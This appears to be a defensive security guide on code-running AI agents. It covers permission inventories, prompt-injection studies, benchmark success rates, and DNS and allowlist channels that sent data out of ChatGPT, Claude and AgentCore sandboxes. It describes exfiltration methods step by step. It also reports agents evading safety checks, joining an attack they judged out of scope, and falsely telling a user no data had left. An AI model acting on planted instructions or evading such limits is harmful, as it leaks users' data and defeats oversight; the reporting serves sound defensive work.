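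A simple test is to have one task save a harmless file with an unusual name. The reviewer then looks for it in a later task, first from the same account and then from a colleague's. If the colleague's task can read the file, the reviewer should add other users' files to the list.

### Following each credential

The list so far covers what the code can reach directly. The code can also reach things indirectly, when an item on the list gives access to something else. For example, a settings file may contain the password to the order database, which may contain a key for the courier's website. The refund program can then reach the courier's website in three steps, although nobody connected the two.

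The reviewer follows each credential on the list to the system it opens, adds that system to the list, and looks there for more credentials. The reviewer is finished when a full pass through the list adds nothing new. Skipping systems already checked prevents endless loops, for example when two databases hold each other's passwords.

The owner of each system can usually say which credentials it accepts and what they allow. Trying passwords on live systems is unnecessary and could lock accounts or set off alarms. If nobody knows what a key opens, the reviewer should list it as unknown rather than leave it out.

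Access to a store of secrets deserves particular attention, because one permission can open many systems. When a developer uses AgentCore Identity to connect an agent to outside services, AWS keeps the API keys or client secrets for those services in its secret store, Secrets Manager, under the customer's own account. Permission to read every secret in that account can therefore give code access to systems that Amazon doesn't run, such as the shop's Slack workspace.

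Some web addresses act as credentials. Unit 42 found that AgentCore's metadata service also returned a pre-signed URL, a web address that carries its own permission. It let a program write to one location in Amazon's internal storage. AWS told Unit 42 that this was expected behaviour and that the address worked only for AWS's own logging. A similar link to a company's files could give access to anyone who had it, so it is worth checking settings files for long web addresses.

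Unit 42 also found a longer attack chain, which it reported to AWS in November 2025. AWS's starter toolkit, a program that sets up agents for developers, created roles with permissions across the whole account. An agent with such a role could read the stored conversations, or "memory", of every other AgentCore agent in the account, and the only other thing it needed was the memory's ID. The same role could download other agents' container images, which hold their packaged software, and the researchers found a memory ID in one of those images.

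An agent with this role could also call other agents and run code in any Code Interpreter in the account. Code Interpreters can have their own roles, so an agent with few permissions could use an interpreter with many more. A reviewer should therefore check what any permission to start another agent or program gives access to, as they would for a password.

### A spreadsheet that read the company's storage

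BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) illustrates why the role matters so much. Kinnaird McQuade, the security company's chief security architect, tested Amazon's Code Interpreter in Sandbox mode, which AWS had described as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

The researchers made a spreadsheet with instructions hidden among its data. The attack depended on an application that put the spreadsheet's text in the model's prompt and ran the Python the model wrote. If the model followed the instructions, its program would contact the researchers' server, carry out the commands it received and send back the results. Sandbox mode blocked ordinary internet connections but allowed name lookups, the requests that find a website's numeric address, so the researchers used these to carry the data.

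They used the interpreter's role through this channel to list storage buckets, the named containers in which S3 keeps files. They then copied three files. One contained customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and the last four digits of their social security numbers. Another contained a key for a payment service, and the third listed a company's revenue for a quarter.

The three files held a total of about 600 bytes of fake data that BeyondTrust had put there for the test. The study therefore shows that the attack worked, but not how quickly someone could copy a large customer database. BeyondTrust also doesn't name the model or report how often it followed the hidden instructions, so the results are much stronger evidence about what an attacker could reach once code is running than about how easily an attacker could get it to run.

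The code read the files with permissions the interpreter already had. BeyondTrust gives two reasons why an interpreter might have too many. One is that several parts of AgentCore can use the same role, because the role specifies only that AgentCore as a whole may use it. A developer might create a role for AgentCore's gateway, which may need to read secrets to connect to other services, and then attach the same role to a Code Interpreter that doesn't need any. The interpreter then has all the gateway's permissions.

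The other reason is the starter toolkit's default role. BeyondTrust found that this role, as described in AWS's documentation, had full access to DynamoDB (Amazon's database service) and to every secret in Secrets Manager, and could read every S3 bucket in the account. Other open-source examples for Code Interpreter used the same role, so a developer who copied one could have granted all this access without choosing to. BeyondTrust didn't demonstrate copying anything from DynamoDB or Secrets Manager, but an attacker with those permissions could have tried.

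A real payment key in the second file would have been a clear case of indirect reach. The role could only read the key from storage, but an attacker might have been able to use it to issue refunds or see customers' payments at another company.

### Amazon's response

BeyondTrust reported the name lookups to AWS on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced the problem three days later. AWS released a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November. In December, it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead. AWS rated the problem's severity 7.5 out of 10 and gave the researcher a $100 gift card.

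AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". It explained that code in Sandbox mode needs name lookups to use S3, and recommended that customers who need complete isolation use VPC mode, which runs the code in their own private network. The S3 requirement explains why AWS allowed some lookups, but its original promise of complete isolation was still inaccurate. Unit 42 independently found the same behaviour and reported it in November 2025.

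In March 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that AWS had changed its documentation of Sandbox mode and wasn't planning a patch, which was correct at the time. As of July 2026, AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* described Sandbox as an environment with "limited external network access".

AWS closed the channel on 15 April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published the study. Parts of BeyondTrust's article still say AWS decided against a fix, but an update at the top reports the closure. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* also describes the risk as "now-mitigated".

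The fix stops data from leaving through name lookups, but it doesn't change the interpreter's role. If the company kept the same role, a program could still read the same three files today and pass their contents to the model, which might include them in its answer. Unit 42 says that customers often attach powerful roles to sandboxed interpreters because they trust the isolation. It gives no figures, but the mistake is understandable, since a developer who believes that no data can leave has less reason to limit what the code can read.

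### What the default role allows now

The permissions that BeyondTrust listed no longer appear in AWS's published role. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, as of June 2026, describes the role that the starter toolkit creates when a developer doesn't choose one. *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, in the main developer guide, describes a similar role. Neither role can read files in S3, use DynamoDB or open secrets in Secrets Manager.

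Both roles can still download container images from every repository in the account, which was the first part of Unit 42's chain. These images can contain a company's source code and settings. However, neither role includes the permission to read other agents' memories, so the chain Unit 42 demonstrated wouldn't work with these permissions alone.

The role in the main guide can also request a token for a user by giving that user's identifier, even if the identifier hasn't been checked with the company's login system. Agents use these tokens to access their users' accounts on other services. AWS advises against this method in production if the application has verified proof of who the user is. A reviewer who finds this permission should ask whether code with the role could request a token for someone else.

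A published policy doesn't prove what a tool actually creates. In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) wrote in late June that the toolkit still came with an overly permissive role. AWS told Unit 42 that roles the toolkit created automatically "should never be used in a production system". AWS now recommends the newer AgentCore CLI for new projects, but says the permissions the CLI creates are also broad and unsuitable for production.

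A change to the documentation also does not change roles that already exist. The toolkit gives its roles names that begin with AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime, so an administrator can search the account for them. The administrator should read every policy attached to each role, since a colleague may have added permissions later. The administrator should also check which role the Code Interpreter uses, because the agent that calls it may have a different one.

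### An invented inventory for the refund task

The numbers in this example are invented. The household goods shop now keeps refunds.csv in S3. The file has 2,000 rows of customer data and is the only thing the refund task needs. To save time, the developer gave the Code Interpreter a role he had created for the shop's monthly reports. That role can read 40 storage buckets and 25 secrets, and six of the secrets each open a different system outside the list.

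The first step counts the 40 buckets and 25 secrets that the role opens directly, which makes 65 items. The second step adds the six systems that six of the secrets open: the order database, the payment provider, the email service, the courier's website, the accounting software and a supplier's ordering system. This brings the total to 71. The other 19 secrets have expired or open things already on the list. The reviewer then searches the six systems and finds the courier's key again in the order database. This adds nothing new, so the count stops at 71.

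The developer then replaces the role with one that can read only refunds.csv. The file contains no credentials, so the total is one item at both steps.

| | Reporting role | Role limited to the file |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the task | 1 file | 1 file |
| Reach after one step | 65 items (40 buckets and 25 secrets) | 1 file |
| Reach after two steps | 71 items (6 more systems) | 1 file |

The totals understate the difference. A bucket counts as one item whether it holds one file or a million, and the order database has records on 180,000 customers, 90 times as many as the task needs. The reporting role was also meant only for reading, but a program could use the payment provider's key to pay refunds and the email service's key to write to customers in the shop's name. A reviewer who looked only at the role's own permissions would have described the refund task as read-only.

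The reviewer should look at what each item contains before deciding what to remove first, because thirty buckets of product photos may be less of a concern than one bucket of payroll files.

The narrower role still lets the code read all 2,000 rows, including names and email addresses that the manager's question doesn't require. It also doesn't limit what the code can reach by other means. If the developer left the order database's password in an environment variable, a program might still open the database and, with the key stored there, the courier's website. The reviewer therefore has to check the other places on the list before recording the total as one.

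The shop should repeat the count whenever the environment changes, and more often if a role covers "all secrets" or "all buckets". Under such a role, the refund program can read a new payroll bucket as soon as someone creates it, even if nobody has changed the agent.

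## How documents, web pages and mistakes misdirect the code

A program that can read 40 storage buckets does no harm while it only adds up refunds, but it becomes dangerous when it uses the rest of its access. This can happen because someone planted an instruction in material the model reads, or because the user asks for something harmful. It can also happen without an attacker, if the model makes a mistake or goes further than the user wanted.

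A safeguard against one of these causes may not protect against the others. A filter that finds hidden instructions in spreadsheets won't stop a model from deleting the wrong folder. The table shows what each cause could do at the household goods shop with two different tools. The first is the developer's fixed tool, which takes two dates and returns refund totals, and the second runs any Python.

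| Cause | With the fixed tool | With a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| A customer types an instruction into the returns form | Nothing, because the tool never returns that column | The model may write a program that reads or changes other files |
| An employee asks for a colleague's salary | Nothing, because the tool only counts refunds | The program reads the payroll file if its permissions allow it |
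| The model misunderstands the manager | Wrong totals | Wrong totals, or an overwritten file |

### Instructions planted in the material

Fixed tools limit an attacker to the actions the developer built, but if the agent has a code tool, the attacker only has to get the model to write whatever program the attack needs. The hidden instructions in BeyondTrust's AgentCore spreadsheet worked this way.

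Code also increases the damage a successful attack can do. A program can copy the shop's order database with one query. An agent that could only look up one customer at a time would need 180,000 calls, and a simple limit on calls would stop it early.

Hostile text can also arrive in agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes a study in which the security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the agent skills that Ox flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or a poisoned tool description, and 44% told the agent to send data out. None ran code at installation, so finding these attacks in a stranger's skill requires reading its instructions as well as checking for program files. The percentages cover only flagged skills, so they don't show how common hostile skills are overall.

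### Requests the user shouldn't make

If an application answers questions by running code, as Vanna did with its charts, letting someone ask a question is close to letting them run a program.

Some requests do harm without touching anyone's data, by consuming large amounts of processor time, memory or disk space. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested how seven models from OpenAI and Google handle such requests. Sixty prompts described the heavy job directly, and the other 1,200 combined 60 jobs with 20 cover stories, such as tuning a system that adds servers when demand rises. The models could run code in their providers' environments, and GPT-4.1 sorted the results into six outcomes. The table omits cases where a model offered a safer alternative, asked a question or wrote code that didn't do the job.

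| Model | Refused | Carried out | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

The models rarely refused. The one that refused most often, o4-mini, also carried out the most requests. The evidence is mixed for Chua's conclusion that cover stories weaken the models' defences. With a cover story, o4-mini carried out 70.7% of requests, compared with 60.0% without one. Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out fewer requests with a cover story (16.0%) than without one (25.0%), although more of its requests with a cover story timed out.

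Refusing isn't always the right response. In one prompt, the user asks the model to create a million small tables and report how much memory they use, which a developer might reasonably want to know. Chua kept the jobs within the usual limits of hosted environments, such as one or two gigabytes of memory, so a job that a model "carried out" didn't necessarily exhaust the environment's resources. Google's environment stopped code after 30 seconds regardless of what the model decided, which helps explain the many Gemini timeouts.

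A program that uses all the memory mostly inconveniences the person who started it if it runs in a separate container, but it can take the site down for everyone if it runs inside a web application. Developers should therefore set limits on time, memory and disk space outside the model rather than rely on the model to refuse. None of Chua's seven models is current, and GPT-4.1 judged its own results as well as the others'. The newer tests described below measure prompt injection instead.

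### Mistakes and overreach without an attacker

A developer who builds a fixed tool can plan for errors. For example, a refund tool can reject any amount above the price of the order. A program the model writes has only the checks the model includes, and the photo-renaming script had none to stop it from overwriting its own results. A mistake inside a loop also affects every item before anyone sees the first result.

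A model that can write code also has more options after a failure than one limited to fixed tools, because it can write a different program and try again. This persistence helps the manager if the problem is a misnamed column, but not if the obstacle is a limit that someone set on purpose.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, when used inside the company, the model occasionally tried to get round safety checks or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain improper access to a service. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, or fewer than 100 in every million. It says the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

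A more extreme case comes from a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran in July 2026. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) summarises an investigation by METR, which studies the risks of AI systems. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope", but concluded that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were taking part. The episode shows that an agent can identify a limit and still ignore it, but not how often an office agent would do so, because OpenAI had set these agents to find and exploit weaknesses.

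A test by Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart is more relevant to ordinary work (Singapore AISI, 2026). Three agents carried out routine tasks with tools connected through MCP, and nobody attacked them. None of the three was fully correct and fully safe across all scenarios. Agents often finished the task but read information they didn't need or passed it to the wrong person.

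With fixed tools, the developer can at least decide which columns a tool returns. A program that opens the whole file can read every column, and the model may include customers' email addresses in a report simply because they were there. A manager who checks only whether the answer is right would miss this mistake.

The size of the problem is less certain. Language models played the users and judged the results, and the researchers found gaps in the judging. Some agents also behaved as if they had detected the simulation.

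### Attacks on code interpreters in real containers

Ba, Li and Li (2026), in *CIBER*, attacked two open-source agents that write and run code. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct, unfiltered access to a command line. OpenCodeInterpreter scans code for forbidden operations, then runs it in a sandbox.

The researchers used 25 risky scenarios, such as reading sensitive files, deleting files or starting unwanted processes. They ran each agent in a Docker container and then inspected the container for changes. This is better evidence than the agent's reply, because an agent can apologise and refuse in its answer while its code still runs. The study covered 57,000 tests and four ways of attacking:

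- In a direct attack, the user types the harmful request. This belongs with the harmful requests above, although Ba and colleagues call it direct prompt injection.
- In an indirect attack, the harmful instruction arrives in the result of a tool or replaces code the model wrote.
- In memory poisoning, the attacker inserts a false conversation in which the agent carried out a similar request and received praise.
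- In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a hidden rule to the developer's instructions, which a particular word then triggers.

The table gives the success rates for the three OpenAI models in OpenInterpreter when the attack used ordinary language.

| Attack | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 67.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| Indirect | 69.6% | 68.7% | 58.3% |
| Memory poisoning | 87.1% | 79.1% | 63.6% |
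| Backdoor | 28.5% | 59.3% | 13.7% |
| Average | 63.2% | 69.3% | 48.0% |

GPT-5-mini had the lowest average of any combination in the study. The other three, small open models adapted for OpenCodeInterpreter, averaged between 49.3% and 52.6%.

Ba and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo in OpenCodeInterpreter to separate the agent's effect from the model's. The average attack success rate fell only from 63.2% to 60.0%, so scanning the code didn't solve the problem. Memory poisoning succeeded much less often (66.9%), but indirect attacks succeeded slightly more often (72.4%).

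One reason may be that scanners look for known dangerous commands, while a model can write the same operation in many ways. Attacks that described the steps of a harmful program in plain English succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for attacks that supplied the program itself. Searching the manager's spreadsheet for code would therefore miss the more effective kind of attack.

She can't use these rates to estimate how likely a hidden sentence in refunds.csv is to succeed. For the indirect attacks on OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers replaced the model's code with harmful code just before it ran, so the model had no chance to refuse. A customer who fills in a returns form can't do that, or rewrite the agent's memory or the developer's instructions. Some scenarios, such as listing the files in an application's folder, are also harmless in many settings. The results are more useful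 for comparing attacks and designs than for estimating risk in a particular product.

### Newer models doing office work

By November 2026, the best models resisted attacks far better than anything in CIBER. The security company PromptArmor took professional tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark, and added attacks modelled on ones it had found in real products. The attackers' goals included stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission. These are some of the success rates from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, with 95% margins of error:

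| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4% (±7.1) |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% (±4.0) |

The difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 is within the margins of error, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is very large. Two products that describe their agents in the same words can carry very different risks because they use different models, and a developer who switches to a cheaper model may lose most of the protection against these attacks without changing any other setting. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that attacks work, but it gave every model the same kind of test.

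A public contest produced a lower figure. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, had 464 people attack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, including some with coding agents, email assistants and agents that operate a computer. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Of more than 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Many attempts were presumably trial and error, so a practised attacker would probably succeed more often.

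### What Anthropic measured in the browser

Anthropic has tested its browser agent against prompt injection several times since 2025. The agent has resisted attacks much more successfully over time, but the tests have also changed.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, covers 123 test cases in 29 scenarios in which Claude acted without asking for approval. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email made to look like it came from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted, and Claude deleted them without checking with the user.

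In November 2025, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The company said even 1% was a "meaningful risk".

By the time Claude in Chrome became generally available in 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against the company's newest models, even with the extra safeguards off. Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks written by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The results below come from the new test. "Current" safeguards are the two automated checks, one on what Claude reads and one on what it is about to do.

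| Model | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Strongest available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Current | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Current | 0.3% |

Anthropic counted only attacks that reached the model, because Claude sometimes finished a task without opening the page with the hidden text. It checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

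One of the two rows for Opus 4.5 gives the 1.4% rate that Anthropic measured with safeguards in November 2025. The other gives the rate against the stronger attacks, which was 16.7%, about twelve times as high. Anthropic had also changed some settings and its grading method, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, a low rate only describes how a product did against a particular set of attacks, and the next set may be more effective.

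The same caution applies when no attacks succeed. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, up to 2.3% of real situations could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. They aren't a random sample, so the uncertainty is greater than this figure suggests.

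Results for one kind of task may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempted attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed when the model worked in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen. A company that plans to use an agent in the browser should ask for attack success rates measured in the browser.

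### Many attempts at a low rate

A success rate per attack doesn't directly give the risk over a month of use. Let p be the chance that one hostile item succeeds, and n the number of hostile items the agent reads. Each item fails with a probability of 1 − p. If the items are independent, they all fail with a probability of (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 10, for example, this is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The table adds two lower rates for comparison: 0.3%, Anthropic's result for Fable 5, and 0.08%, the upper limit Anthropic gives for Opus 4.8 in a test that combines known attack techniques.

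| Success rate per item | 10 hostile items | 100 hostile items | 300 hostile items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 26.0% | 59.4% |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 21.3% |

Only hostile items count towards n. Nearly all ordinary web pages contain no attack, so an agent that reads 300 of them doesn't face a 95% chance of compromise. But an attacker can sometimes raise n easily. Anyone can submit the shop's returns form 100 times, whereas getting 100 hostile files into a folder that only the manager uses would be much harder.

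The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose every attack text has a 1% chance of working each time it is sent. Sending one text 100 times would then have a 63% chance of working at least once. Now suppose that one text in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average rate is still 1%, but sending the same randomly chosen text 100 times has only a 1% chance of working. The attacker would need 100 texts that really differ from one another to get back to 63%.

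Real results seem to lie between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which a very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the formula would predict about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

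Attack tools can also produce less variety than they appear to. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden. They trained a small model to resist attacks, once with 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and once with 4,282 from another. The version trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst result, new attacks succeeded against it in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The researchers suspect that the tools mostly reworded a few tricks. A vendor's claim to have tested thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence unless the vendor also states how many different techniques those attacks used.

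Dependence between attempts can also hurt the defender. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, may rise over time. One success can also leave an instruction in a settings file or in the agent's memory, which makes later attacks unnecessary. Text that works against one company's agent will probably work against others that use the same model and safeguards, so many customers could be compromised at about the same time.

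### Falling rates and persistent attackers

When Anthropic published its first browser results, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted that it could be a good idea to let such an agent act alone without completely reliable protection.

The makers can fairly answer that his figure is out of date. Opus 5 had no failures in Anthropic's browser test. In another Gray Swan test, which didn't depend on Anthropic's own attacks, 5.5% of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded within 15 attempts, and 2.0% of those on Opus 5. These figures already take some persistence into account. An outside attacker is also usually at a disadvantage compared with a tester, because he may not know which model reads his text or whether the attack worked.

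Later results support the critics' argument about persistence more than the 11.2% figure. In the screen-based test of Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. With a better training method developed by the researchers in Help Net Security's article, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. PromptArmor's 10% for Opus 5 differs from Anthropic's zero, probably because PromptArmor used other attacks and tasks, without the safeguards built into Claude in Chrome. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

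Attack success rates have fallen enough that letting a current browser agent read public web pages from a profile with no sensitive logins is much easier to defend than it was in August 2025. The same figures don't justify giving the code a broader role. At 0.3%, an attack on the refund task is equally likely to succeed whether the program can read one file or 40 buckets and 25 secrets, but in the second case the shop could also lose its order database and the key to its payment account. The rates also don't cover the harmful requests and honest mistakes described above, which can occur without any hostile text.

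## How data leaves an environment that is meant to be closed

An attacker whose hidden instruction takes control of the code still has to get the shop's customer data out. Between September 2025 and October 2026, researchers found ways to send data out of restricted environments run by OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. Vendors often promise that this can't happen because the code runs without internet access. Some researchers hid data in the lookups that computers make to find websites, and others sent it through a service that the environment's rules permitted. None of them had to break out of the container or virtual machine.

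### What "no internet access" leaves open

An environment advertised as having "no internet access" often blocks only ordinary web connections. It may still look up domain names, install packages through the vendor's server or use a storage service, because many tasks fail without these. A quick test can miss this, since a program that tries to load a website gets an error, which seems to confirm the vendor's claim.

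*A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), a post on Vercel's blog, lists several paths out that designers have overlooked. They include unrestricted DNS lookups, an empty allowlist that the software treats as allowing everything, a web address that two pieces of software read differently, and a trusted package service that relays traffic. In each case, the virtual machine can work exactly as designed while the data gets out. A vendor's description of how well it separates customers from each other is therefore little evidence of whether data can leave.

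### A message inside a name lookup

Programs use the Domain Name System (DNS) to find a site's numeric address from its name. A program sends a query to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches the server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner can run that server.

A DNS lookup can carry text out of the environment. Suppose a program looks up "kettle-212.example.com". Even if no such site exists, the full name reaches the server responsible for example.com, whose operator can record "kettle-212". A resolver forwards the lookup, so the program never connects to that server directly, and a firewall that blocks only web connections doesn't stop it. The reply can also carry text, so an outsider can use it to send commands to the program.

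Each lookup carries very little data, since a full domain name is limited to about 250 characters. At 125 characters of data per lookup, sending the 2,000 email addresses in the refund file would take 400 lookups, assuming an average of 25 characters per address. Copying a large database this way would be slow, but a password or a one-sentence summary of a contract would fit into a single lookup.

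### The medical report that left ChatGPT's container

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) describes a leak in ChatGPT's data analysis environment, which blocked direct connections to the internet but still answered name lookups as part of its normal operation.

Name lookups bypassed the protections OpenAI had placed on more obvious ways for data to leave. ChatGPT's web search was built to keep sensitive chat content out of the queries it sends. OpenAI also lets people set up custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, that can connect to outside services. Before a GPT sends data to one of those services, the user sees the destination and the data and decides whether to allow it.

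The researchers' first attack began with a prompt that the user pasted into the chat. People often copy prompts from websites that promise better results, and the researchers suggest that an attacker could also advertise one as a trick for unlocking paid features. Someone trying such a trick expects strange text, so a suspicious passage would attract less attention. Every later message could then leak. Depending on the prompt's wording, the program could send the user's words, text from uploaded files or ChatGPT's conclusions.

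In the second attack, the user didn't have to paste anything, because the researchers put the instructions into a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, then described some symptoms and asked for help. The GPT gave a normal-looking assessment, and the researchers' server received both the assessment and the patient's identity.

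An attacker gains a lot from taking the model's conclusions instead of the whole document, because the conclusions are short enough for a narrow channel and the model has already picked out what matters. Sending a long contract might take thousands of lookups, while sending its price and termination date takes only one. OpenAI doesn't give the makers of GPTs access to users' conversations with those GPTs, so this channel also bypassed a privacy rule that users might have relied on.

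The user then asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the data anywhere. It answered that it hadn't and that the file was stored only in a secure internal location. According to Check Point Research, the model assumed its environment couldn't send data out, so it didn't recognise the lookups as a transfer or ask for approval. Asking an agent whether data has left is therefore a poor check, because the agent may answer no even when data has left.

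The researchers also used the channel to run commands in the container and receive the results. The commands came from outside the chat, so ChatGPT's safety checks didn't apply to them and nothing appeared in the conversation.

When Check Point Research reported the problem, OpenAI said it had already found the flaw itself. OpenAI finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before the study came out. Check Point Research doesn't say whether anyone had used the channel against real users. It also gives no success rate, so the study is good evidence that the channel existed but doesn't show how reliably a pasted prompt would have worked.

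### The same gap in Claude's environment, twice

Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* describes a very similar weakness in Anthropic's code environment for Claude. A filter correctly blocked web connections, but the environment looked up a site's name before the filter checked the request. Data placed in the name could therefore leave through the lookup even when the filter blocked the connection.

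For the first test, the researcher put a document in Google Drive that looked like a company policy on using Claude. One section told Claude to run a mandatory check that its sandbox blocked outside traffic. When the user asked for a summary of the document, Claude followed these instructions by copying an earlier chat message into its code environment and running the supposed check, which sent the message out of the sandbox.

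The program's visible result was a refused connection, which disguised what it had done. Anyone who saw it would probably have taken it as proof that the block worked.

The test also shows that the inventory of what code can reach is incomplete. A program can't normally read the conversation, which is separate from the code environment. But Claude can write any part of the conversation into a file, which the program can then read. A reviewer should therefore count the whole conversation as within reach, along with anything Claude can fetch from connected accounts such as Google Drive.

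Zenity reported the problem on 28 November 2025. Anthropic confirmed it within a week and paid a reward, and on 12 December the researcher found the channel closed. When he tried again a few months later, the channel was open. Anthropic told him it already knew that a newer version of its software had brought the problem back.

The researcher then uploaded a file in a Python format that can run code when opened, and Claude opened it to see what was inside. This started a program that took commands from the researcher's server and returned the results through name lookups. Claude couldn't reply while the program ran, so a user would have noticed only a long wait.

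He reported this on 29 May 2026. Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate the same day because another researcher had already reported the reopened channel. Zenity Labs doesn't say when Anthropic closed the channel again, and it mentions no real abuse of either version.

The first test used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models are much better at ignoring instructions in documents. This lowers the chance that someone will use such a channel, but doesn't close it. The second test didn't depend on an instruction, since Claude only had to open a file.

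OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon independently left name lookups open in environments they described as restricted, and BeyondTrust's study of Amazon's AgentCore relied on this flaw. A reviewer should therefore ask any vendor about lookups specifically. Public lists of flaws don't always help, because some problems aren't listed. The AgentCore problem had no number in the catalogue that many companies use to track vulnerabilities (The Hacker News, 2026). The history of Claude's environment is also a reason to ask again after updates, since a confirmed fix may not last.

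### An allowed address, but someone else's account

Blocking name lookups doesn't stop data from leaving if the code can send it to a destination on the allowlist. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how this could happen with Claude.

Anthropic released Claude's file creation feature with new network controls on 21 October. The default setting was called "Package managers only", but it let Claude do more than download software libraries. The list of allowed addresses also included api.anthropic.com, which developers use to call Claude from their own applications and where Anthropic offers file storage.

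*Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack that began when a user asked Claude to summarise a document containing hidden instructions. Claude saved the user's most recent conversation to a file and uploaded it to Anthropic's storage. The file went to the attacker's account because the instructions had supplied the attacker's access key. The network filter checked only the destination address, which was Anthropic's own, so it allowed the upload.

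This channel could also carry much more data than name lookups. Anthropic's storage accepted files of up to 30 MB, and the attacker could upload several. Sending 30 MB at 125 characters per lookup would take about 240,000 lookups.

The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused for a long time, especially when the attacker's key was visible in the text. Rehberger eventually found a disguise that worked but didn't publish the full instructions. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone used the method against real users.

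Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October. Within an hour, Anthropic closed the report as out of scope for its reporting programme because it considered this a model safety issue. Rehberger argued that it was a security flaw in the default network settings, which let the file go to a stranger's account. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and said it had closed this one because of a mistake in its process.

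Rehberger had the better argument. A model that refuses most malicious instructions makes the attack harder, but a malicious instruction doesn't always look like one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic's testers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a plausible instruction to fetch AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter had no hidden text to find because the real user gave the instruction.

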